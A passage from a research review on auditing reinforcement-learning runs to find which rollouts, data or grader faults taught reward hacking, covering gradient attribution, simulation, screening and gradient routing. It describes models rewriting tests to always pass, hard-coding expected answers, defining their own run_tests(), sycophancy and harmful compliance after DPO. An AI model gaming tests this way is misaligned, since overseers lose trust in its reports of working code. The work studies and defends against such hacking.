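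The rollouts that received the bonus are the correct answers against which a tracing method can be checked. The paper's base rates imply that about 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts received it. Nautiyal repeated the training with three random seeds, keeping all other settings the same. On 20 test prompts, the final models wrote QZXBT 100, 40 and 70 percent of the time.

The key is useful only if those rollouts affected the behaviour. Nautiyal had checked this by retraining in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout the run. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts didn't change the rate on any seed. This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts, taken together, strengthened the behaviour. The paper doesn't specify whether the retrained models wrote their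 own later rollouts, so the drops could be replay or recollection effects.

On the first seed, the model still wrote QZXBT about 65 percent of the time without the boosted rollouts. Most of the behaviour on that seed seems to have come from the ten warm-up examples, which no search of the reinforcement-learning log would find.

The same thing can happen by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warmed up models on solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for arithmetic puzzles. About 1.2 percent of the solutions cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in 96 percent of its final answers. When the cheating solutions were removed from the warm-up, cheating stayed near zero after the same reinforcement learning. A perfect attribution method applied only to the reinforcement-learning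 log would have found the rollouts that amplified the cheating but missed the warm-up data that started it.

### One score for each training step

Keeping one gradient per training step takes the least storage, but gives all 16 rollouts in a step the same score. Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by these scores, took as many from the top as there were boosted rollouts, and measured what fraction of those were boosted. The targeted methods compare each step's gradient with the gradient of producing QZXBT. A control ranks steps by gradient size alone. The table gives the results for the three seeds in order.

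| Ranking | Whole run | Only the period when the bonus applied |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| TracIn | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Random order | 0.087, 0.100, 0.081 | 0.475, 0.476, 0.443 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
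| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 |

The targeted methods reached a precision of 0.4, against 0.09 by chance, but ranking rollouts by gradient size beat all of them on two of the three seeds. The targeted methods had found the period when the model was learning, but within the bonus period no method did noticeably better than random order. That period contains a fifth of all rollouts and every boosted one, so picking from it at random gives a precision of 0.43 to 0.47, higher than any method managed over the whole run.

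Gradient size works so well here because of GRPO's normalisation. If the rewards in a group differ at all, dividing by their standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the group size, which is four here. In a group whose rewards were otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.08 would produce the same advantages as a bonus of 8. A group with identical rewards contributes nothing. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many of its groups had differing rewards, and paying a bonus to a random half of the rollouts creates such differences. Ranking by gradient size identifies the bonus period without using any information about QZXBT.

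The formula also suggests a weakness in the answer key. Suppose all four replies in a group contain QZXBT and otherwise score equally, but only two are eligible for the bonus. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the pushes towards and away from QZXBT roughly cancel, and the group as a whole teaches the model little about the word. It still adds two rollouts to the key and a full-sized gradient to the step. Groups like this must have become common as the behaviour spread.

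The failure within the bonus period, however, is weak evidence against the estimators. A typical step mixed boosted and unboosted rollouts that shared a single score, so no estimator could have told them apart. Even the best possible ranking would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

### One score for each rollout

Separating the rollouts within a step requires a gradient for each one, and computing it requires the rollout's text. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes, from which the text can't be recovered. Nautiyal therefore generated new rollouts with the model from step 100 and tested whether the scores ranked rollouts containing QZXBT above rollouts without it on the same prompt. The measure is an AUC over these pairs, where 0.5 is chance. None of these rollouts had been used in training, so this tests whether gradients can be used to detect the behaviour, not whether they can be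 used to trace it.

Fluency, the average log-probability of a reply's tokens, confounded even recognition. By step 100, between 82 and 93 percent of replies contained QZXBT, so a reply without it was unusual for the model and tended to have a low probability. Fluency alone could therefore predict the label to some extent. On seed 2, it had an AUC of 0.724 over 882 pairs, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and at most 0.669 for the targeted scores. On the other two seeds, it also did at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same rollouts.

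Nautiyal then removed whatever a linear fit on fluency could explain. The target also changed, to the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. Sindlinger and colleagues use a similar contrast for influence functions, since subtracting two nearly identical sentences cancels most of what they share. The results, with 95 percent intervals, were:

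| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (cosine with the target) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Gradient direction beats chance on seeds 1 and 2, and gradient size beats chance on seeds 0 and 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had required direction to beat both chance and gradient size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met these requirements. Seed 1 came closest, with an interval 0.152 wide.

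Nautiyal then had the seed-1 model generate another set of rollouts. Direction fell to 0.526, with an interval that included 0.5, which reversed the earlier result for that seed. Nautiyal concludes that any attribution figure from a single run is unreliable, including the paper's own.

I would put less weight on the reversal than on the differences between seeds.

Sampling noise could explain the difference between the two sets, which is about 1.8 standard errors if the second estimate is as precise as the first. It is a poor explanation for the gap of about 3.5 standard errors between seeds 0 and 1 in the gradient-size results. Either way, a researcher who had trained only seed 1 and sampled once would have reported that direction works, while one who had trained only seed 0 would have reported that it doesn't.

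The same two confounds, gradient size and fluency, could also affect GRIFT, the gradient fingerprints Wang and colleagues used to recognise hacks. Scaling each fingerprint to length 1 removes gradient size. The tests also concentrated on checkpoints where hacking had not yet taken over, and fluency should be a weaker clue to hacking there. But Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT only with two other hack detectors, so it's unclear how much of its success a fluency score would reproduce.

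### The tokens that carry the behaviour

One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone was closer to a target built from QZXBT in the model's real responses than to one built by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply. Nautiyal measured cosine similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with the first target, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with the second. An auditor who writes a sample hack by hand, instead of taking one from the model's own rollouts, could end up with a target that points slightly the wrong way.

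The alignment is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because the two gradients being compared are for the same word in similar contexts. This model also uses the same parameters to read and write tokens, which gives the gradients more in common. Some alignment would probably appear even if the model had learned nothing from those tokens. Nautiyal mentions the shared parameters as a caveat and calls the result a lead.

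Dilution helps explain why scores for whole rollouts work poorly. Suppose every token's gradient has the same length and points in an unrelated direction. If one token's gradient has a cosine of 0.23 with the target, the gradient for a rollout of n tokens has a cosine of 0.23/√n. That is 0.023 for 100 tokens and 0.0023 for 10,000. BehaviorTrace compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which adds noise of about 0.004 and would hide the signal in the longer rollout. A hack that takes up more of the rollout would be diluted less.

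### What an attribution claim has to show

The stored gradients must first include the parameters that learning the behaviour changed. An early version of BehaviorTrace stored gradients for only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary. QZXBT was not one of those entries, so every score computed from the gradients was meaningless. The later version assigns every parameter to one of 65,536 running sums, which approximately preserves the similarities between gradients.

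It must also be possible for a good method to pass the test. If Nautiyal had required a precision of 0.6 from the step-level scores, even a method with perfect knowledge of the answer key would have failed. Calculating the score expected by chance and the best achievable score beforehand takes a few minutes and prevents this.

The method also has to outperform simpler explanations. Nautiyal's checklist includes gradient size and fluency, and the step-level results suggest adding the date of the rollout. When the planted behaviour is a word, an even stronger alternative is to search the text for QZXBT and keep the matches with high advantages, which nearly reproduces the known list of episodes that taught it.

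Answer format is another possible explanation for a high gradient score. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON. After a correction for noise, the cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same type of format, and near zero for the same benchmark in different types of format. These were supervised examples, but the problem probably affects rollouts too. If the sample hack is a short shell command, gradient scores may be high for every rollout that ends in a short shell command, so the comparison should include honest rollouts in the same format.

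Li and colleagues included such decoys in a supervised test with a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which paired a trigger with a wrong answer. The decoys contained the same trigger in a context where the answer stayed correct. TracIn hardly ever picked the decoys when its target was the model's score for the planted answer. It scored 0.872 on a scale where random order scored 0.105. With the loss on the whole response as the target, it scored only 0.481, and three other gradient methods stayed below 0.23 with every target. Gradient size alone scored 0.115, barely above random. Since this test was supervised and did not use GRPO, that result fits Nautiyal's view that GRPO's normalisation is what makes gradient size so informative.

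Li and colleagues also removed the top-ranked 10 percent of examples and retrained, a step missing from Nautiyal's checklist. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.9 percent to about 5 percent, with little loss of accuracy on clean questions. Nautiyal's leave-out check removed the rollouts in the answer key, which shows that the key is sound but not that removing the rollouts a gradient method selects would have any effect. Removing the selected rollouts is the more important check for an auditor of a real run, who has no answer key.

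Finally, the claim should hold over several training runs and several sets of sampled rollouts. The runs also need checking. The run for one of Nautiyal's seeds had resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the checkpoints and answer keys of two runs. It looked normal until a count of the rollouts revealed the error.

### Other planted causes in reinforcement learning

Two other groups have planted causes in reinforcement learning, though neither tried to trace the behaviour to individual rollouts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a known fault in the grader. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a language-model judge, and added 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They also recorded the unaltered score, so they could see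 when the two scores diverged. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to hacking, which by their measure began between steps 68 and 478.

Where hacking began last, the odds of finding the feature in a successful early answer were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one, while where it began first, the odds were about equal. This may be because learning to do the task well makes a feature less common if good answers rarely contain it, but six runs are too few to settle this. If this explanation is right, honest rollouts help determine when a hack spreads, and a search for cheating would miss them.

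In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested a way to detect whether a company had trained on documents it had promised not to use. In about 1 percent of the training interactions, they planted a rare marker in the document and gave feedback that favoured an unusual stylistic feature whenever the marker appeared. They trained 100 models for each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without. On the question-answering dataset, the test identified 67 percent of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. Even with 100 models, the interval for the 67 percent figure was wide, from 33 to 77 percent.

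That is a much easier question than which rollout taught a habit, and the answer was still uncertain for any one model. Auditors could also use the technique in another way. Before trusting an attribution tool on a hack, a developer could plant a harmless behaviour in a training run and check whether the tool finds its source. If the tool fails, the developer has a good reason not to use it on the hack, though passing wouldn't guarantee that it works there.

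### From a nonsense word to a long agentic rollout

BehaviorTrace tests one model of 1.5 billion parameters, one algorithm and one word. The rollout-level scores come from a single point in training, when the behaviour was already close to saturated, and only the cosine method went through the fluency controls. A word that is easy to find by searching text isn't necessarily easy to find in gradients, particularly when nearly every reply contains it, so failing to trace a nonsense word doesn't show that a method would fail on a subtle hack. A hack that has so far reached only 20 percent of rollouts might give clearer results. The study is a strong reason to require controls, but a weaker reason to think that gradient attribution can't work in reinforcement learning.

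Real agents work for much longer before they are scored, and their hacks take up a small part of the rollout. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent trajectories. The agents typically did legitimate work before the exploit, and 80 of the 314 trajectories contained more than one independent exploit. A gradient for the whole rollout mixes the hack with the legitimate work around it, which should make tracing harder, according to the dilution estimate above.

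The hack may also be hard to locate within the rollout. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on the records of agents working in a computer terminal, then deleted one action at a time to see which ones its score depended on. In hacked rollouts, deletions in the first fifth accounted for about 54 percent of the total effect on the score. An agent may inspect the tests or describe its plan long before it acts, so this result could still be consistent with exploits that come after honest work. The detector is also limited to 4,096 tokens, and the researchers estimate that a typical rollout has around 10,000, so it may not have seen the later parts. A version trained without the agents' written reasoning had an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.947 for the full version. The hacks missed by the version without reasoning consisted mostly of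 listing, opening and searching files, which honest agents also do.

Tracing hacks to single actions may be feasible. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that in long tasks with many turns, the tokens in which an agent acts provide most of the informative training signal, even though reasoning tokens far outnumber them. Giving those tokens more weight in training raised performance by an average of 34.6 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. If hacks follow the same pattern, scoring each command separately would avoid most of the dilution. A command that overwrites a test file is also easier to search for than a flaw in a mathematical argument. But no test with a planted behaviour has yet shown that such scores can identify the commands that taught a hack, and the scores would miss a hack that depends on a series of innocent-looking steps.

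Nautiyal replaced lost samples with new ones, which is also harder to do with long rollouts. An agent's hundredth command depends on the files it has changed and the errors it has seen, so a regenerated rollout may never reach the same situation. This gives developers another reason to keep complete logs, including tool outputs, and checkpoints from before the hack became dominant.

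## Experiments that remove data or repeat whole runs

If hacking takes over a training run at step 80, it might have taken over at step 60 or step 120 with a different random seed. Without knowing how wide that range is, an auditor can't tell whether removing some rollouts made a difference. The direct way to measure the range is to repeat the whole run several times, changing only the seed.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from LeetCode. Its 325 runs under 33 recipes produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

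The grader had one of two deliberate loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function, run_tests(), would evaluate the solution but did not show the function. The model earned full reward if it wrote its own run_tests() and its program passed. In the other 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests and the grader gave full reward for passing those alone, so a program could earn it by hard-coding the expected answers.

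### How much of the timing is chance

The researchers ran eight Qwen3-4B recipes ten times each and recorded hacking onset, the point at which hacks reach half of all rollouts. They then split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. Across 100 such splits, the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. For one order of problems, it was off by 44.5 percent.

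The average slightly understates the role of chance because it includes one recipe with an error of exactly zero. This is presumably because hacking rarely took over before the end of that recipe's runs, and when it doesn't, the researchers record the run's last step as the onset. The other seven recipes have an average error of 26.9 percent.

If an auditor removes some rollouts, retrains five times, and finds that the median onset comes 20 percent later than in five unaltered runs, the removal may not have caused the delay, because two groups of unaltered runs typically differ by more than that. The starting model's hacking rate doesn't reliably predict onset, since models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach it.

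### Simulating a run problem by problem

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator from these runs, also called SimHack. It replaces the model's billions of parameters with three probabilities for each problem: that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. The starting values come from rollouts sampled before training.

At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws the specified number of rollouts from their probabilities. It normalises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch. Let Δ[i, k] be the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of behaviour k on problem i, where k is "correct" or "hack" and the comparison is with "anything else". Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

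Δ_new[i, k] = Δ[i, k] + η · ( A[i, k] · Δ[i, k] + b[i, k] )

Here η follows the learning rate. A amplifies or dampens the shift that has already happened, and b adds a new push. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, and b has the form

b[i, k] = average over rollouts r of aᵣ · ( V[i, k] · U[j, c] )

where rollout r came from problem j and showed behaviour c, and aᵣ is its normalised reward. U and V are short vectors that the simulator learns. U represents how a behaviour on one problem affects others, and V how strongly a problem responds. A rewarded hack on a grid-colouring problem can thus make hacking more likely on an unrelated string problem. With nearly 1,000 problems and two behaviours, a full table of these effects would have about four million entries, which is why the simulator uses short vectors.

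The sum includes only correct and hacking rollouts. Honest failures affect it only through the mean and standard deviation of their group, so the simulator has no direct term for hacks becoming more likely because training discourages honest failures.

The researchers fitted U, V and the other parameters to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model that all used the same recipe. The simulator then predicted onset for the larger model's eight recipes, using 100 simulated runs for each. Its median was off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for the estimate from five real runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

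This comparison understates how well the real runs predict onset. Both groups of five come from the same ten runs, so when one group is early the other tends to be late. With averages instead of medians, the error would be exactly twice that of using the average of all ten as the guess, which suggests that such a guess would be off by about 12 percent. SimHack therefore does roughly as well as someone who knows the typical onset from ten real runs. That is impressive for a simulator fitted to a smaller model, but it doesn't show that simulation beats real training.

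The method also requires compute beyond the training runs themselves. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49. But the starting probabilities for the run_tests() loophole came from 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts, as many as 17 average training runs produced.

### The same problems in a different order

Because a simulated run takes almost no compute, Deng and colleagues could try many orders of the same problems. They designed several by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on them. For comparison, they also used a random order and orders that put the most hack-prone problems first, the most hack-prone last, or the easiest first. The onset of hacking came 96.6 percent later on average with the four selected orders. Before onset, models trained on those orders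 also solved 4.7 percent more problems honestly, in relative terms.

The four comparison orders include the easy-first one, which led to hacking earlier than many alternatives, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller. But the problems and the loophole were the same in every order, so how much a given hack contributed to the habit must have depended on when it came up in training. An attribution score measured under one order may therefore not hold under another.

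Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could also make hacking start earlier, as one would expect if a larger sample is more likely to contain the first few hacks.

### Which problems spread hacking

The simulator's additive term, b, also gives each problem a score for how much a rewarded hack on it increases hacking elsewhere. The paper shows a sample program for each of the three highest-scoring problems. The first program contains three known answers and returns 0 for every other input. The second returns its input unchanged except when the input is 1. The third reverses some strings and joins them, which could as easily be a naive attempt to solve the problem as a hack.

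In the runs with visible example tests, most programs that passed only the examples were flawed attempts at a real algorithm. Clear hard-coding was much rarer but eventually took over, probably because copying expected answers from the prompt works on every problem, while a flawed algorithm for one problem is useless on the next. An auditor who looked for the most common failures in the log would have focused on the flawed algorithms instead of the hard-coding.

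The ranking is still only a hypothesis about which problems cause hacking. Deng and colleagues tested the curricula in real training runs, but they report no separate experiment in which they removed the top-ranked problems and retrained. The runs with example tests also appear to have used a single random order. If so, each problem always came at the same points in training and alongside the same other problems, and the simulator could separate the problems' effects only through chance differences in the rollouts. A problem could then score high partly because it came up just before hacking rose sharply. A fair test would compare removing the top-ranked problems with removing the same number of other problems on which the model hacks just as often.

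### Withholding the hacks

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) removed data from real runs. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps in a coding environment with the same run_tests() loophole, using ten random seeds per setting. They counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. With no intervention, all ten runs ended up hacking.

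One of their interventions, screening, drops every flagged rollout before GRPO computes the advantages. The rollout doesn't count towards the mean or standard deviation of its group, and its own policy gradient is zero. Since screening also applies to the new rollouts the model generates as training continues, it measures a recollection effect for a whole class of rollouts. This is close to the ideal experiment for testing whether training on hacks makes a model learn to hack.

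The researchers screened with the environment's own labels, so the filter caught every hack that met their definition. Hacking still appeared in four of the ten runs. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed the real ones, so two kinds of rollout stayed in training. In one, the model wrote its own tests and failed even those. In the other, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and so earned full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests, and a model with that habit needed little further change to start replacing them without solving the problem.

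An auditor who listed the hacks in this log would have missed part of the cause. Deng and colleagues use a broader label, which counts a correct program as a hack if it comes with tests that would pass bad code. Screening by that label would probably have removed more of the data that taught the model to hack, but nobody has tested this.

The withheld hacks still clearly mattered, because a gap as large as ten runs against four would arise only about one time in a hundred if screening made no difference. The size of their effect is much less certain, since four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Screening also shrinks the batch when it removes many rollouts, so some of the benefit could come from less training. Nautiyal's leave-out check on planted rollouts controlled for this by removing an equal number of other rollouts for comparison.

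### Penalties and monitor accuracy

Instead of screening out a flagged rollout, training can keep it and lower its reward. In the coding environment, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing, and the penalty was 3. A correctly flagged hack therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest program that compiled but failed. Training would then discourage the hack in any group that included an unpenalised success, whereas screening only avoids reinforcing it.

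Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time by flipping the true labels at random. Hacking became less common as accuracy rose. Their calculation of the rewards helps explain why. Let q be the monitor's accuracy and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. If all programs compile, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3q

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q)

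The last term accounts for an inaccurate monitor also penalising honest work. When hacking broke out, about 35 percent of honest attempts succeeded. At that rate, with a 90 percent accurate monitor, a hack earns an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. At 70 percent accuracy the figures are 1.4 and 0.65, so hacking earns more reward. The two averages are equal when q = 1 − s/2, which is 82.5 percent here. This is only a rough guide, since GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, not averages over the whole run.

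Screening gives clearer evidence for tracing than a penalty does. A penalty adds a training signal that the original run lacked, so if hacking disappears, the cause may be the new signal rather than the absence of the old one.

The formula also implies that hacking is less attractive when honest work succeeds more often. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing the training problems with easier ones. The starting success rate was 20 percent on the original set and 49 percent on the easiest set, which had the same number of problems. Without a monitor, six of ten runs on the easiest set ended up hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average than on the original set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

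This fits the finding that starting with the easiest problems speeds up hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest rollouts succeed and compete with the hacks. In both cases, part of the cause is a lack of honest successes, which a search of the log for suspicious rollouts can't reveal.

If all ten unaltered runs hack and six of ten altered runs do, that is only weak evidence that the alteration reduces hacking. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least that large has about a 9 percent probability if the alteration has no effect. At least five of the ten altered runs would have to avoid hacking for that probability to fall below 5 percent. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run for a model with four billion parameters, so testing one suspected cause with twenty runs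 takes 160 to 240 GPU-hours.

### Confining what flagged rollouts teach

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave flagged rollouts in training but restrict which parameters they can change. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. An unflagged rollout updates both adapters. A flagged one updates only the second, with its gradient doubled so that the total update towards the behaviour stays about the same. Both adapters are active while the model generates rollouts, so it keeps hacking during training. At the end, they delete the second adapter. They also do some training with only the first adapter, in a separate environment without the loophole, so that the model still works after the deletion.

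They tested this on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, after the same kind of warm-up on data that included some cheating. The monitor flagged only one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. With both adapters, the trained model used this hack in up to 38 percent of rollouts. After the deletion, it hacked in 1.6 percent, averaged over eight seeds, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. In a version of the environment where hacking was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

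Deleting an adapter doesn't by itself explain this result. When every rollout updated both adapters and the researchers deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of rollouts. What the model learned from the flagged rollouts was therefore separable from most of what it learned about arithmetic.

Unflagged rollouts also updated the second adapter, so deleting it removes some honest learning, and perhaps some effects of hacks that the monitor missed, along with what the flagged rollouts taught. The training data were still collected by a model that was hacking, so the deletion doesn't show what would have happened if the hacks had never occurred. Developers also have to set up the adapters before training, so the method can't be used on a run that has already finished.

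The same experiments show that one hack can replace another. When Ward and colleagues penalised the flagged hack, the model stopped using it but hacked in other ways in about 26 percent of rollouts. In the run with two adapters, where the flagged hack still earned its reward, the other kinds never became common. Ward and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model already getting full reward from one hack has little to gain from discovering another. If so, removing every example of a hack from a log could leave the overall hacking rate fairly high, even though those examples taught the model that hack, so an auditor should measure each kind separately.

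Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, where the method didn't always work. Hacking often fell substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks, though task performance often suffered. But in one environment, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. The second adapter evidently didn't always generalize from one kind of hack to the others.

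A larger test used supervised learning on recorded agent sessions, half of which contained hacks. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with labels for only a fifth of the hacking sessions, then prompted it to hack on 99 new tasks. It hacked on none of them, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30 percent, as did the model before training. Filtering prevented the model from learning new hacking but didn't remove its existing tendency to hack. The test had only one training run per method, so it doesn't measure variation between seeds.

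### Concentrated and diffuse causes

All these experiments remove a class of rollouts that somebody has already identified. An auditor may be able to narrow the cause down further, depending on how it is spread over the data. Two studies of preference data show how much this can vary.

Both studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than online reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the answer marked as chosen more likely relative to the one marked as rejected. The pairs are fixed before training starts, so replay and recollection are the same.

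Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) concerns OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. To find the source, the researchers took 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the average internal activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. They then averaged these differences to get a direction that represents the change in behaviour.

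They then computed a similar difference for every training pair, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with that direction. In most of the top pairs, the prompt asked for something harmful, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78 percent but slightly reduced performance in mathematics.

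When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, this ranking worked better than a gradient method or a language-model judge, although both did better at the smallest number tested. Because Goodfire retrained after each removal, the result is causal evidence about the pairs as a group. It doesn't show that each pair contributed, and the group is large, at 8 percent of the dataset. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst models worked even better, with a reduction of 84 percent.

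*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a different behavior in the newer OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked the model factual questions, objected when it answered correctly, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce the rate.

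The dataset apparently contained no obvious source of sycophancy. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Chosen answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9 and 6.4 percent). The researchers also tried the reverse, using another method to select the 25,000 pairs that should have encouraged sycophancy most. Under the original training settings, a model trained on these pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The selection method worked on a different dataset, so a faulty method probably doesn't explain the result.

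The amount of data mattered more than the choice of examples. Sycophancy grew steadily with the number of random pairs, and the full effect required at least 75,000. The random pairs came from a half of the dataset in which one large model had written all the chosen answers and one small model all the rejected ones. Removing 60,000 pairs would leave at least 65,000 of that kind, plus the other half of the data, which also has some effect. So the filter could hardly have succeeded, however well it ranked the pairs.

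Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the two models that wrote the answers. The large model was about 22 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on pairs of their answers produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and reversing which model's answers counted as chosen lowered it to 0.6 percent. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

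Failure to remove a behaviour by filtering has two quite different explanations. A cause can be diffuse, as here, with a tiny contribution from each of very many examples. Or it can be redundant, with many examples each able to teach the habit almost alone. Training on a small sample helps to tell them apart:

| How the cause is spread | Remove a small suspect group | Train on a small group only |
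|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Behaviour falls | The right examples teach it, random ones mostly don't |
| Redundant | Little change | A few relevant examples teach it |
| Diffuse | Little change | The effect is weak and grows with the size of the group |

In online reinforcement learning, the rollouts responsible for a hack may change during a run, from a few early ones while the hack is rare to thousands of redundant ones once it is common. The model still learned to hack in four screened runs, which suggests that behaviour that looks only partly like hacking also contributes.

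An auditor with enough compute should therefore begin with the widest suspect class, such as every rollout that redefines a test function, and screen it out throughout several complete training runs. If hacking persists, searching within that class is pointless. If it stops, the auditor can divide the class in half by problem and screen out one half at a time. If removing only one of the halves stops the hacking, the search can continue in that half. If hacking persists when either half is removed but stops when both are, the cause is redundant or diffuse, and no shorter list of rollouts will explain it.

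## Tracing a habit to errors in the reward

A single mistake in the grader may explain a hack even when no short list of rollouts does. For example, a rule that counts a clean exit as a pass can cause thousands of early exits. An auditor who suspects the rule could delete a misgraded rollout, keep the rollout but correct its score, or correct the grader and train again. These experiments can give very different results.

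### Deleting, regrading and repairing

Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −3 for exiting early, a 4.7 percent chance. During training it exits early 20 times. The faulty grader passes every attempt, and each pass adds 0.3 to the log-odds. A correct score of 0 would have subtracted 0.1. The table keeps the logged attempts the same and ignores everything else the model learns.

| Change to the log | Final log-odds | Final rate of early exits |
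|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 95.3 percent |
| Delete one early exit | 2.7 | 93.7 percent |
| Regrade one early exit | 2.6 | 93.1 percent |
| Delete all 20 | −3.0 | 4.7 percent |
| Regrade all 20 | −5.0 | 0.7 percent |

Deleting one rollout has almost the same effect as regrading it, and both results wrongly suggest that the grader's mistake hardly matters. But deleting all 20 returns the model to its original habit, while regrading them teaches it to avoid early exits.

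Neither calculation exactly predicts the result of a new run with a correct grader. In that run the model would exit early less often, so it would have fewer failures to learn from, and its final rate would probably fall between 0.7 and 4.7 percent. A repaired grader may also change scores that nobody had questioned, such as those of honest solutions that the old grader wrongly marked as failures. Under GRPO, each changed score shifts the advantages of the other rollouts in its group, as in the four-rollout example.

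A developer deciding whether to repair a grader needs the result of a new run with the repaired grader, because that grader will score rollouts that the old log doesn't contain. Deleting data is the right test for someone who plans to filter data and leave the grader alone. Regrading a fixed log approximates the repair with less compute, and it works best when the repair would have changed the later data little.

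Developers do sometimes rerun training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that some graders had seen the models' private reasoning, reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no change in a measure of how well that reasoning can be monitored. Redwood accepts this as evidence against a large effect but argues that the measure could have missed a rare and dangerous one.

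### An exact replay of a driving agent's training

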